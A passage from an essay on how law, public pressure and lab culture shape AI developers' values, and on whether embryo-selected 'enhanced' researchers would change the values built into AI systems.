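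These pressures limit what one founder can do, but they don't always favour the public. Chinese models avoid certain questions because of Chinese law. The law can also protect a developer's values from the state. In the United States, the government tried to punish Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the government in March 2026, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #162*.

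How well rules work also depends on the people who apply them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, wants people to look beyond particular rules and new laws to the culture inside the companies. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees, arguing that anyone determined to get around a rule can find a way. He thinks Anthropic's culture is noticeably better than OpenAI's but still inadequate.

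Outside pressure works best on products the public can see. Customers can't complain about a model a company uses only internally, and a laboratory with a decisive lead might be able to ignore everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to act before any laboratory gains such a lead, for example by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. De Bie compares the problem to journalism, which democracies keep free and competitive without trying to make every newspaper neutral. This approach seems sensible for chatbots, but it offers little protection if one developer gets far ahead.

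### What enhancement would add

Nobody can yet compare systems built by enhanced and ordinary researchers. The differences between today's models seem to depend on the language of the text, the maker's country and market, the owner's opinions, and the quality of the training. Enhancement would directly affect only the quality of the training. For example, an enhanced engineer in Beijing would still have to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration, and one at xAI would still work for Elon Musk.

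Enhanced researchers might find better ways to train AI systems so that the values they learn carry over to new situations. In the terms used above, this would raise s and leave v mostly unchanged. That would be very valuable in a laboratory with good aims, but dangerous in one whose owner wanted power.

Selecting for intelligence might also change people's values slightly. In 2024 Tobias Edwards and colleagues studied more than 300 American families and found that the sibling with the higher polygenic score for cognitive performance or education tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian. Embryo selection relies on the same sort of difference between siblings. But even if a gain of one standard deviation in IQ shifted someone's views by 0.3 standard deviations, a gain of 6.5 points would shift them by only about 0.13 standard deviations. Less authoritarian builders might be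 less inclined to seize power, but answers to a political questionnaire are weak evidence of what someone would do with a superintelligence.

Wealth and upbringing would probably have a larger influence than embryo selection. Some of the first parents to pay for embryos' intelligence scores work in Silicon Valley, and their children will grow up with its money, contacts and opinions. If those children later build AI in an unusual way, the best comparison will be with their siblings who were not selected.

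A single government or company that controlled an enhancement programme could have a much greater effect on values. It could choose whom to enhance, educate them from birth, and place them in its own laboratories. The enhanced people would then get their values from whoever ran the programme, and their extra ability would make them better at building those values into a machine.
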